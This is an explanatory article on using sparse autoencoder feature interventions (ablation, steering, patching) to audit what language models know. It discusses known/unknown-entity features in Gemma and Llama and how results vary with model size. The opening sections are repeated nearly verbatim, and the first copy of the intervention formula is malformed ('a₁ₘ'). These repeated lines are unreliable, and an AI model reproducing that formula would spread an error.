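# Interventions on sparse features as evidence of what language models know, across model sizes

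## What it means to audit knowledge by changing a model's features

A knowledge audit tries to establish whether a language model has, uses, lacks or has lost a given piece of knowledge. The obvious way to run one is to ask the model questions. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, also split the model's internal state into many components called features, change one of them while the model runs, and watch the output. If a correct answer disappears when a feature is set to zero, sometimes the feature held the knowledge, but quite often the experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. The same experiment may also give a different result on a larger or smaller model.

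Suppose a language model completes the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" with "Sidney Lumet". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model knew who directed the film or guessed, which is a reason to look inside the model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this prompt, along with others about films, songs, cities and basketball players, to study whether models recognise the names they are given.

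A correct answer alone does not show that a model has recalled a fact. A model that has never learned where Astrid Lindgren was born may still complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older model, completes correctly and that earlier research had treated as recalled. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on shortcuts of this kind, and that 365 concerned subjects too little known for memorisation to be likely. Their stricter standard for recall requires the answer to be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and not to be explained by surface cues such as the sound of a name. Lumet is harder to guess than Sweden, because the film's title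 gives no clue to its director, but a model could still get the answer right by picking a famous director of American dramas from the right decade.

A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and drew a distinction that ordinary accuracy scores miss. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it gets it right more than half the time in at least one setting that closely resembles the original text, such as the article cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it gets it right more than half the time on each of four questions, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33%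 of them. Most of their errors were therefore failures to recall facts they had encoded.

Repeating the question does not reliably bring such facts out either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three mid-sized open models and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Whether the model "knows" those answers depends on how far one accepts a separately trained classifier as evidence of the model's own knowledge. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better-chosen context might have led the model to produce them. Still, a model can contain evidence about a fact that its answers do not show, which is a reason to audit its features.

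### The residual stream and its dictionary

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the vector, which is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through these vectors, which makes them a natural place to intervene.

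The coordinates of the vector rarely mean anything one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned set, the dictionary. Write r for the residual vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a list of activations, one per feature:

a = Enc(r)

In the dictionaries of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of r for each feature, keeps the sum if it exceeds that feature's own learned threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. Most features are therefore at zero on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the directions d₁, d₂, … of the active features and a constant b:

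r̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The reconstruction r̂ is never perfect, and the difference is the error term, e = r − r̂. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty on the number or size of the activations. Nothing in this objective favours features that match human concepts or whatever the model itself computes with. People or other models label the features afterwards, based on the texts on which each one is active.

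A toy case shows the parts at work. Let the residual stream have three coordinates and the dictionary three features, each reading and writing one coordinate, with a threshold of 1 and b = 0. (Real dictionaries have thousands of features, usually more than the stream has coordinates, so their directions overlap.) Feature 1 means "film title", feature 2 "familiar name" and feature 3 "unfamiliar name". At the last token of *12 Angry Men* the vector is

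r = (3, 2, 0.5)

The famous film's third coordinate falls below the threshold, so a = (3, 2, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 2, 0) and the error is e = (0, 0, 0.5). An obscure film has the vector (3, 0, 2), and its activations are the same, so there is no error. Suppose the later layers compute a margin equal to the second coordinate minus twice the third. The model names a director if the margin is positive and declines to answer if it is negative. The margin is 2 − 1 = 1 for the famous film and 0 − 4 = −4 for the obscure one.

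### Three ways to edit the vector

An intervention on features replaces the activations a with chosen values a′ and leaves everything else in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the form that keeps the error term, which in the present notation is

r′ = r + (a′₁ − a₁)d₁ + … + (a′ₘ − a₁ₘ)dₘ, where a₁ₘ is simply the old activation aₘ of the last feature.

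## What it means to audit knowledge by changing a model's features

A knowledge audit examines whether a language model has, uses, lacks or has lost a given piece of knowledge. The obvious method is to ask the model questions. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, also split the model's internal state into many components called features, change one of them while the model runs, and watch the output. If a correct answer vanishes when a feature is set to zero, the feature may have held the knowledge, but quite often the experiment supports only a weaker conclusion. The same experiment may also give a different result on a larger or smaller model.

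A model might complete the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" with "Sidney Lumet". That answer alone doesn't show whether the model knows who directed the film or guessed, so there is reason to look inside the model. The prompt comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which used prompts about films, songs, cities and basketball players to study whether models recognise the names they are given.

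A correct answer alone does not show that a model has learned a fact. A model that has never learned where Astrid Lindgren was born may still complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", because the name sounds Swedish. This example comes from *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024), which examined 1,209 facts that the older model GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier research had treated as recalled. The paper judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too little known for memorisation to be likely. It counts a completion as recall only if the answer is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and surface cues such as the sound of a name do not explain it. Lumet is harder to guess than Sweden because nothing in the film's title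 points to the director, but a model could still get him right by picking a famous director of American dramas from the right decade.

A wrong answer does not necessarily mean that a model lacks the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished encoding a fact from knowing it, which ordinary accuracy scores do not do. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it gets it right more than half the time in at least one setting that closely resembles the original text, such as the article cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions, two of which give the answer and ask for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning, so most of their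 failures involved facts they had encoded.

Repeating the question does not reliably elicit such facts either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three open models and trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal state. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Whether the model "knows" those answers depends on how much weight one gives to a classifier trained separately from the model, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better-chosen context might have elicited them. Still, a model can contain evidence about a fact that its answers do not show, and an audit by features can look for that evidence.

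### The residual stream and its dictionary

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. This description goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Later layers receive the results of earlier layers only through these vectors, so the vectors are a natural place to intervene.

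The coordinates of the vector rarely mean anything one by one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions taken from a large learned set, the dictionary. Write r for the residual vector at one token. The encoder turns it into a list of activations, one per feature:

a = Enc(r)

In the dictionaries of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release for Google's Gemma 2 models, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of r for each feature, keeps the sum if it exceeds that feature's own learned threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. Most features are therefore at zero on most tokens. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the directions d₁, d₂, … of the features and a constant b:

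r̂ = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

The reconstruction r̂ is imperfect, leaving an error term e = r − r̂. Training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty that keeps the activations sparse. This objective does not reward features for matching human concepts or whatever the model itself computes with. People or other models label each feature afterwards by examining the texts on which it is active.

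In a toy example, the residual stream has three coordinates and the dictionary has three features, each reading and writing a different coordinate, with a threshold of 1 and b = 0. Real dictionaries have thousands of features, usually more than the stream has coordinates, so their directions overlap. Feature 1 means "film title", feature 2 "familiar name" and feature 3 "unfamiliar name". At the last token of *12 Angry Men*, the vector is r = (3, 2, 0.5). The third coordinate is below the threshold, so the activations are a = (3, 2, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 2, 0) and the error is e = (0, 0, 0.5). For an obscure film, the vector is (3, 0, 2), the activations are also (3, 0, 2) and there is no error.

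In this example, the later layers compute a margin, which is the second coordinate minus twice the third. The model names a director if the margin is positive and declines to answer if it is negative. The margin is 2 − 1 = 1 for the famous film and 0 − 4 = −4 for the obscure one.

### Three ways to edit the vector

An intervention on features replaces the activations a with chosen values a′ and leaves the rest of the vector in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the form that keeps the error term. In the present notation it is

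r′ = r + (a′₁ − a₁)d₁ + … + (a′ₘ − aₘ)dₘ

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, or to an average value, and runs the rest of the model. Steering adds a multiple α of a feature's direction, r′ = r + αd, regardless of the feature's current activation. Patching sets a feature's activation to its value on another prompt. The results of these edits for *12 Angry Men*, with the obscure film as the other prompt, are as follows.

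| Edit | Calculation | New vector | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | r | (3, 2, 0.5) | 1 |
| Ablate "familiar name" | r − 2d₂ | (3, 0, 0.5) | −1 |
| Steer with "unfamiliar name", α = 4 | r + 4d₃ | (3, 2, 4.5) | −7 |
| Patch "unfamiliar name" from the obscure film | r + (2 − 0)d₃ | (3, 2, 2.5) | −3 |
| Drop the error term, edit nothing | r − e | (3, 2, 0) | 2 |

The last row shows why the auditor keeps e. Replacing the original vector with its reconstruction moves the margin from 1 to 2 before the auditor changes any features. An ablation would then lower the margin to 0, which looks like a drop of one unit from the original margin, when the ablation actually lowers it by two.

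All three proper edits turn an answer into a refusal, but they are not equally informative. Patching uses a value that an actual prompt produced, and it covers four of the five units that separate the two films. Steering pushes the margin to −7, lower than the obscure film ever produces. This is harmless in the toy model, where the later layers only add and subtract. The later layers of a real network do more than that, so pushing a feature far outside its natural range (the values it takes on ordinary inputs) can set off computations that no ordinary input would. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, make this their main argument against treating steering results as evidence of how a model works.

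The edits in the table change whether the model names a director, but none of them alters the name Lumet itself. An auditor who reported that ablating feature 2 "removed the knowledge of who directed the film" would therefore have misdescribed the effect of the ablation.

### What an auditor may want to certify

To certify that the model represents the fact, an auditor needs a readout of the internal state that picks Lumet over other plausible directors, on prompts not used to build the readout. This test still needs controls. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, describes earlier experiments in which classifiers of this type also learned to reproduce random labels, which shows that some of their success can come from the classifier's own training. "Represents" should mean here only that the information can be read from the internal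 state.

Certifying that a model uses a fact to answer takes more evidence than showing that the fact can be recovered from its internal state. Joshi and colleagues cite the language model BERT as an example. A classifier can recover parts of speech from BERT's internal state with more than 97% accuracy, but when researchers removed the information that such classifiers exploit, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. To show use, an auditor has to change the internal state and check that the answer changes accordingly, preferably using values that occur naturally. Che and Li do this by copying a feature's value between matched prompts in both directions, and by restoring the value after damage upstream.

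A patch can produce the expected output without showing how the unedited model produces it. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this argument, made by Makelov and colleagues, with a numerical example. Prompt A gives the vector (2, 0, 1) and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0). The output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. Patching B with A's value along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (1, 1, 0), whose output is 1, the same as A's. The patch succeeds completely by the usual standard, but in the unedited model the outputs differ because of the third coordinate, which the patch doesn't change. The patch instead uses A's value in the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, to change the second, which is zero for both prompts. Che and Li point out that Makelov and colleagues found this illusion in a layer's own hidden units and thought the residual stream was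 less prone to it. This reduces the risk for the audits considered here but doesn't remove it.

Showing that the model lacks the fact is harder still, because it means showing that no way of asking would succeed. An inactive feature is weak evidence of this. In the toy example, the "unfamiliar name" feature was at zero on *12 Angry Men* while half a unit of the same signal was in the error term and lowered the margin. Lamsiyah and colleagues give two further reasons. A dictionary can split one concept over several features, and a specialised feature can absorb a general one, so that the general one stays inactive when its concept is present. An ablation that has no effect is also weak evidence, since another part of the model may carry the same information. Good evidence would be failing to find the fact with any reasonable test, including paraphrases and reversed questions, contexts close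 to the original text, and readouts of the internal state that do find facts the model is known to have.

The remaining claim is that somebody has removed the fact. It needs all of the above and a before-and-after comparison showing that the model once had the fact and has kept its other knowledge. An ablation acts only while the model runs and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the answer returns when the auditor lifts the edit. Such an edit can block a fact and show where blocking works, but it cannot by itself delete the fact.

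### Which rung a feature intervention stands on

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, in which evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. The first rung covers associations, such as a feature being active when the model answers correctly. The second covers interventions, where changing the feature changes the answers, on average, over the prompts tested. The third covers counterfactuals, which concern a single case, such as what the model would have said on a particular prompt, given the answer it actually gave, if the feature had been different.

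Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the gap between the first two rungs is wide. Natural prompts move the residual stream only in some directions. The function that maps the residual vector to the output can therefore be given an extra term that is zero on every natural vector but slopes in a direction the prompts never explore. This term changes no correlation an observer could compute, but it can give an edit in that direction an effect of any size and either sign. In their example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose the example after the fact, but the pattern holds across their four pairs of model and dictionary.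 Predictions from a linear fit to the activations got the direction of an ablation's effect right in only 17–35% of cases, against 91–97% for predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to small changes.

Ablation, steering and patching are all interventions, the second rung of the causal ladder, though patching looks like a counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its fifth layer had been in the state that "The Colosseum is in" produces. One can copy that state over and read off "Rome", but on their account this is only the middle step of a counterfactual. Before it, one has to infer what else about the original run led to "Paris". After it, one has to hold those factors fixed, which requires a structural model of how the internal variables depend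 on one another.

Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a network can be rerun on the same prompt with the edit. If the auditor has the weights and switches off random sampling, nothing about the edited run seems to remain hidden. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers. But the rerun shows only what *this edited vector* produces, while a knowledge claim depends on what the model would have answered had it not known the film. Many different vectors could represent that condition and produce different answers, and the rerun can't establish which vector is the right one.

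A patch that changes the answer shows that the patched state is sufficient, on average and under the tested conditions. It does not show that the state is necessary or the only route to the answer. Researchers often overlook this distinction. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half could suggest a higher rung than the evidence supported. That share is a rough estimate because language models did most of the classifying.

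### Two reasons a result may not carry over to another size

Everything so far concerns one model. Suppose that ablating "familiar name" makes a small model decline the question about *12 Angry Men*, but the matching ablation has no effect in a model ten times larger. One possible explanation is that the larger model reaches the answer by another route, or by several at once, or holds facts that the smaller one never stored. Calderon and colleagues found that size alone increases what a model encodes without necessarily improving recall.

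The other explanation is that the measuring tool differs, because each model needs its own dictionary of features. Feature 2 in one dictionary has no built-in counterpart in the other, so researchers have to find the match. One feature in the small model may also correspond to five in the large one, in which case ablating any one of the five leaves most of the signal in place. Steering strengths may not be comparable either. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its activation gives the same reconstruction, so "steering at strength 4" can change activations by different amounts in two dictionaries.

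Training dictionaries the same way for every model size helps only partly. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every layer at every size gets dictionaries of the same two widths, about 16,000 and 262,000 features. The largest model therefore has a hundred times the parameters of the smallest but the same number of dictionary features per layer. If an effect fades from the smallest model to the largest, the auditor can repeat the test with the wider dictionary or with a dense direction, which is computed directly from the activations without a dictionary. If the effect returns, it was present in the larger model but the first dictionary missed it.

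## Known and unknown entities in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando and colleagues found real counterparts of the toy example's "familiar name" and "unfamiliar name" features in the small model Gemma 2 2B. They showed that steering with the unknown-name feature makes the chat version of the model decline almost every question about a player, film, city or song it does not know. In October 2026, Che and Li set the same features to values that ordinary prompts produce, which had very little effect. The two results are compatible, because steering showed that an auditor can make the model decline, whereas Che and Li were trying to measure whether the model relies on these features without steering.

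### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues collected 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They had the model complete a sentence about each entity's listed attributes, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a song's artist and album. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got every one wrong, and they discarded the rest.

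Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are rough, because a model can guess a right answer or fail to recall a fact it has learned. Discarding the entities between known and unknown also makes the task easier than a real audit, where partly learned names are often the interesting ones. The labels are specific to each model, so a film that Gemma 2 2B never properly learned may count as known for the 9B version.

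To find the features, they read the residual stream at the last token of the name, which is "Men" in *12 Angry Men*. For every feature in every layer they computed a separation score:

s = (share of unknown entities on which the feature is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

A score of 1 means that the feature is active on every unknown entity and on no known one. The score for a known-entity feature swaps the two shares. Ferrando and colleagues computed the scores separately for players, films, cities and songs, and picked the feature of each kind with the highest minimum score across the four, so a feature that only picks out obscure basketball players would not be chosen. They also excluded features that are active on more than 2% of random tokens. The selected features were a known-entity feature in layer 13 and an unknown-entity feature in layer 15 of the model's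 26 layers. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

These features are unlikely to track only how surprising the text is, even though the tokens of an obscure name are hard to predict. On ordinary web pages, Ferrando and colleagues found that the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability the model had given to the token was below 0.07 in all three models they studied. This is not quite conclusive, because the features are inactive on the great majority of tokens, which keeps any such correlation small, and tokens that activate the unknown-entity feature did tend to be somewhat less predictable.

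Another test used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and the known-entity feature on 6%. The unknown-entity feature was active more often, as expected, but it was inactive on the other 47%, most of which the model cannot have seen in training. An auditor therefore can't treat its inactivity as proof that the model knows a name.

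### What steering did

For the steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues used the chat version of the model and turned the prompts into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?". They added α times the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn, with α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual vector. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the model abstain almost every time, meaning that it gave no substantive answer and said it lacked information. The same steering made it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered abstention only slightly, but it made the model invent a birth date for Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

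The dictionaries came from the base model, before the chat training that teaches a model to decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take the steering result as evidence that chat training reuses a mechanism the base model already had.

The output changes unevenly as α increases. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the model answered Berlin without steering and Germany at α = 100. At 200 it said it lacked access to real-time information. At 500 it went back to describing him, as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word.

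They also edited the model's weights. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part along the unknown-entity direction d, a row vector of length one:

W′ = W − (Wdᵀ)d

This edit prevents every component from writing along d at any token. After the edit, the model abstained much less often on unknown entities. Unlike steering, the edit removes a signal without pushing activations to extreme values.

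The unknown-entity feature may cause abstention partly by blocking recall of an entity's attributes. Transformers move information between tokens through attention, and certain attention heads, the units that carry it out, move these attributes from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the feature at α = 100 lowered their attention even to names the model knows.

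Ferrando and colleagues found features of the same kind in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Steering had similar but weaker effects there. Llama already abstains on most questions about unknown entities, so they also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made Llama abstain more often and the weight edit made it abstain less often, but steering with the known-entity feature did not make it answer more often.

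Ferrando and colleagues compared how much each model's top unknown-entity feature and ten random features lowered attention to the name. The top feature lowered it significantly more in 9 of 10 comparisons in Gemma 2 2B, 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B, and all 10 in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B, however, the second-ranked feature did so in 9 of 10. An auditor who tested only the top feature would have missed this and reported that the mechanism weakens in the larger Gemma.

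### The same features at natural values

Che and Li distinguish four claims about a feature. *Association* means that the feature's value separates two conditions, here known and unknown entities, on examples not used to select it. *Control* means that editing the feature changes the behaviour as predicted. *Sufficiency* is the fraction of the natural difference in behaviour that the feature's natural value reproduces. *Use* is how much the model's own computation depends on the feature. They treat steering as evidence only for control.

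The features' association with known and unknown entities persisted in a held-out set of 800. Given one random known and one random unknown entity from that set, the known-entity feature ranks them correctly about 87% of the time and the unknown-entity feature about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Che and Li also reproduced the steering effect. At α = 400, steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention was nearly universal in the original experiment, and the difference is mostly due to scoring. Ferrando and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases, and that method gives a rate of 92% for the same steered replies. Che and Li instead classified replies with a language model, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 against human labels.

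They then looked at how far steering had moved the feature. The feature's encoder and decoder directions overlap only partly, so adding one unit of the decoder direction raises the encoder's reading by about 0.28, and an α of 400 raises it by about 113. The median reading at the name went from 4.8 to 117.8, whereas the highest reading on any unedited question was 31.7. Even an α of 200, at which the model first professed ignorance about Leo Barnhorst, raises the reading by about 56.

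Che and Li took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the reading at the last token of the name to chosen values. Setting it to 15.5, near the 95th percentile of unedited readings, raised abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, a difference of 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 117.8, the level that steering reaches, raised abstention by 12 points, to 49%.

The 12-point effect is still far smaller than the 46 points from the published steering, measured the same way. This is probably because the published method also edits the tokens after the name, up to the end of the prompt. Most of the published effect therefore seems to depend on adding an unfamiliar-name signal to question marks and turn markers, where there is no name to recognise.

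Che and Li tested the known-entity feature with a change that happens in ordinary text, where the same entity can have a common name and a rare one. For example, a prompt can ask for the genre of *Battlefield Play4Free* or of "BFP4F", which is the same video game. Across 500 such pairs, the common name made the model 11.2 points more accurate than the rare one and also raised the known-entity feature. If the feature carried this benefit, copying its value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt should recover it. Copying the feature alone changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6, while copying the whole residual vector at that token raised accuracy by 10.6 points. The benefit is therefore present at that token, but this feature does not carry it.

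### Installation, removal and rescue

The test at a reading of 15.5 used only questions about unknown entities. The feature is often already active on such questions, so raising it more may have had little further effect. Che and Li's main tests avoid this weakness by exchanging values between matched questions.

Take a question c₀ about a known entity and a question c₁ about an unknown one, from the same kind of prompt. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the feature's natural values on them, and let Y(c, z) be the average rate of abstention on questions c when the auditor sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the difference in abstention between the unedited questions:

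Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known entity. Removal copies the known entity's value into the question about the unknown one. Che and Li express both as fractions of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Downstream rescue takes two edits. The auditor edits an earlier layer on the question about the unknown entity, so that the feature and the abstention rate both fall, and records the new rate Y_U. With that edit still in place, the auditor restores the feature's natural value further on and records Y_UR. The score is the fraction of the damage that the restoration repairs:

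rescue = (Y_UR − Y_U) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U)

Installation measures sufficiency. To measure use, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue results, since a feature the model depends on can fail one test and pass the other. They applied the tests to the two published features and to dense directions computed as the difference between the average residual vectors of unknown and known entities. They also tested a set of grammar features in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

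| What the auditor edits | Installation (sufficiency) | Removal | Rescue | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run | at least 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run | at least 0.20 |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) | 0.61 |
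| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement features, Pythia-70M, decoder write | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) | 0.95 |
| Same features, encoder-matched write | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) | 0.98 |

Gemma abstained on 86 of 148 questions about unknown entities and on 45 of the 148 matched questions about known ones, so the natural contrast is 41 questions, or 27.7 points. Installing the unknown-entity feature's value in the questions about known entities raised abstention by five questions, or about 3.4 points. The 0.12 in the first row is this increase as a fraction of the natural contrast. The model stopped answering thirteen questions and started answering eight others, so the net change of five could easily be chance. All four intervals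 for the two published features include zero.

The size of the edit does not explain this result. For the single features, Che and Li divided the requested change by the overlap between encoder and decoder, which makes the edit for the unknown-entity feature about 3.5 times as large as it would be without the division. The average difference between a known and an unknown entity was 4.6 on the encoder's scale, or roughly 16 units along the decoder direction, while the published steering adds 400.

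The dense direction in Gemma did better than either feature on the same 148 pairs, with a removal strength of 0.61. So Gemma appears to depend on some signal of familiarity at the name, and the published features appear to capture only a small part of it. A dense direction and a feature with the same label are different objects. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B into dictionary features, and the feature for the concept itself was among the top twenty at most 0.4% of the time.

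### A case where the features pass

Che and Li report two cases in which an edit within the natural range worked. These cases help interpret the weak results, which would mean little if the tests always gave them. One case used a dense direction for refusing on instruction in Gemma 2 2B. Setting this direction to its average value on prompts that tell the model to refuse raised refusals by 29 points on 100 held-out prompts.

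The stronger case is subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, where the model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Earlier researchers had identified 147 features, in six places in the model, that contribute to this preference. Che and Li measured the preference as the singular verb's logit (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) minus the plural verb's logit. They also made new test pairs with 58 groups of nouns, because 113 of the 120 rows in the published test set repeated material from the set used to find the features.

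On the new nouns, the average margin was −3.2 logits after plural subjects and +4.1 after singular ones, a difference of 7.3. Installing the singular values after a plural subject moved the margin from −3.2 to +3.7. Removal and rescue had nearly as complete an effect. Editing random sets of features, matched for number and how often they are active, moved the margin by only 0.3 to 0.7 logits, though these edits were about half as large.

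This supports the claim that the 147 features, as a group, are sufficient and are used on short prompts of this form. It doesn't support the conclusion that grammar is represented in features and familiarity is not, because the comparison is between 147 features at six places and one feature at one place. Also, "The nurse" and "The nurses" differ in one respect, while a known film and an unknown film differ in many.

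### Why the way a value is written matters

The last two rows of the table use the same features, nouns and requested values, but Che and Li wrote the values into the residual stream in two different ways. Their decoder write is the ordinary feature edit, which adds the requested change along each feature's direction. Because these directions overlap, running the encoder on the edited vector does not return exactly the requested values. For the encoder-matched write, they instead searched for a change δ to the vector r such that the encoder returns the requested values for r + δ.

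The encoder-matched write produces the requested dictionary values far more accurately than the decoder write. For installation, its average error was at worst 0.0000003, against 0.21 for the decoder write. Yet installation fell from 0.95 with the decoder write to 0.80 with the encoder-matched write, and rescue fell from 0.88 to 0.56. This is because the later layers read the residual stream, not the encoder's output. Many different changes δ to the residual stream would produce the requested values, and the one the search finds need not resemble the change a singular noun makes.

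Both writes led the model to prefer the right verb on about 99% of the pairs, so counting only right answers would have made them look equivalent. But the average error in the margin was 0.6 logits with the decoder write and 1.5 logits with the encoder-matched write.

For the dense directions, Che and Li bypassed the dictionary and set the projection on the direction v to the requested value q:

r′ = r + (q − v·r)v / ‖v‖²

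Writing the same values through the decoders produced an edit whose component at right angles to v was about three quarters as long as the edit itself. The phrase "set the familiarity signal to its natural value" therefore doesn't adequately describe an experiment without the direction, the layer, the tokens and the method of writing the values.

### Why Llama and Gemma come apart

In Llama, installing the dense direction's value for an unknown entity in questions about known entities raised abstention from 120 to 280 of 400 questions, close to the 299 for unknown entities. Removing the value from questions about unknown entities lowered abstention only from 299 to 287. In Gemma, by contrast, installing the value had a weak effect and removing it had a fairly strong one.

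Simple rules for combining signals can produce such asymmetries. If a model abstains when *either* of two signals marks a name as unfamiliar, adding one signal makes it abstain, but removing one when both are present changes nothing because the other remains. If the model abstains only when *both* signals are present, removing one stops the abstention, while adding just one has no effect. Llama looks more like the first case, and Gemma more like the second.

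The rescue results only partly support the idea that either signal is enough in Llama. If it were, restoring one signal after an upstream edit had removed both should bring the abstentions back, but this recovered only 13 of the 50 abstentions lost. Gemma's result, 2 recovered out of 22, better fits the idea that both signals are needed. Che and Li suggest that later layers may compensate for the edits (self-repair), in which case removal and rescue would understate the role of the directions. Another possibility is that the 50 questions were unusual and Llama had been relying on something else for them all along.

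Llama is four times the size of Gemma 2 2B, but the data do not support explaining the difference in their results by greater redundancy in larger models. The two models come from different companies and differ in training data, architecture and chat training. Che and Li edited layer 15 in both, which is a little past the middle of Gemma's 26 layers and just before the middle of Llama's 32. The rescue tests also damaged different upstream layers. With only one model at each size, any of these differences could explain the results as well as size does. The attention results of Ferrando and colleagues are also evidence against a simple size trend, because the 8B Llama resembled the 2B Gemma, while the 9B Gemma differed from both.

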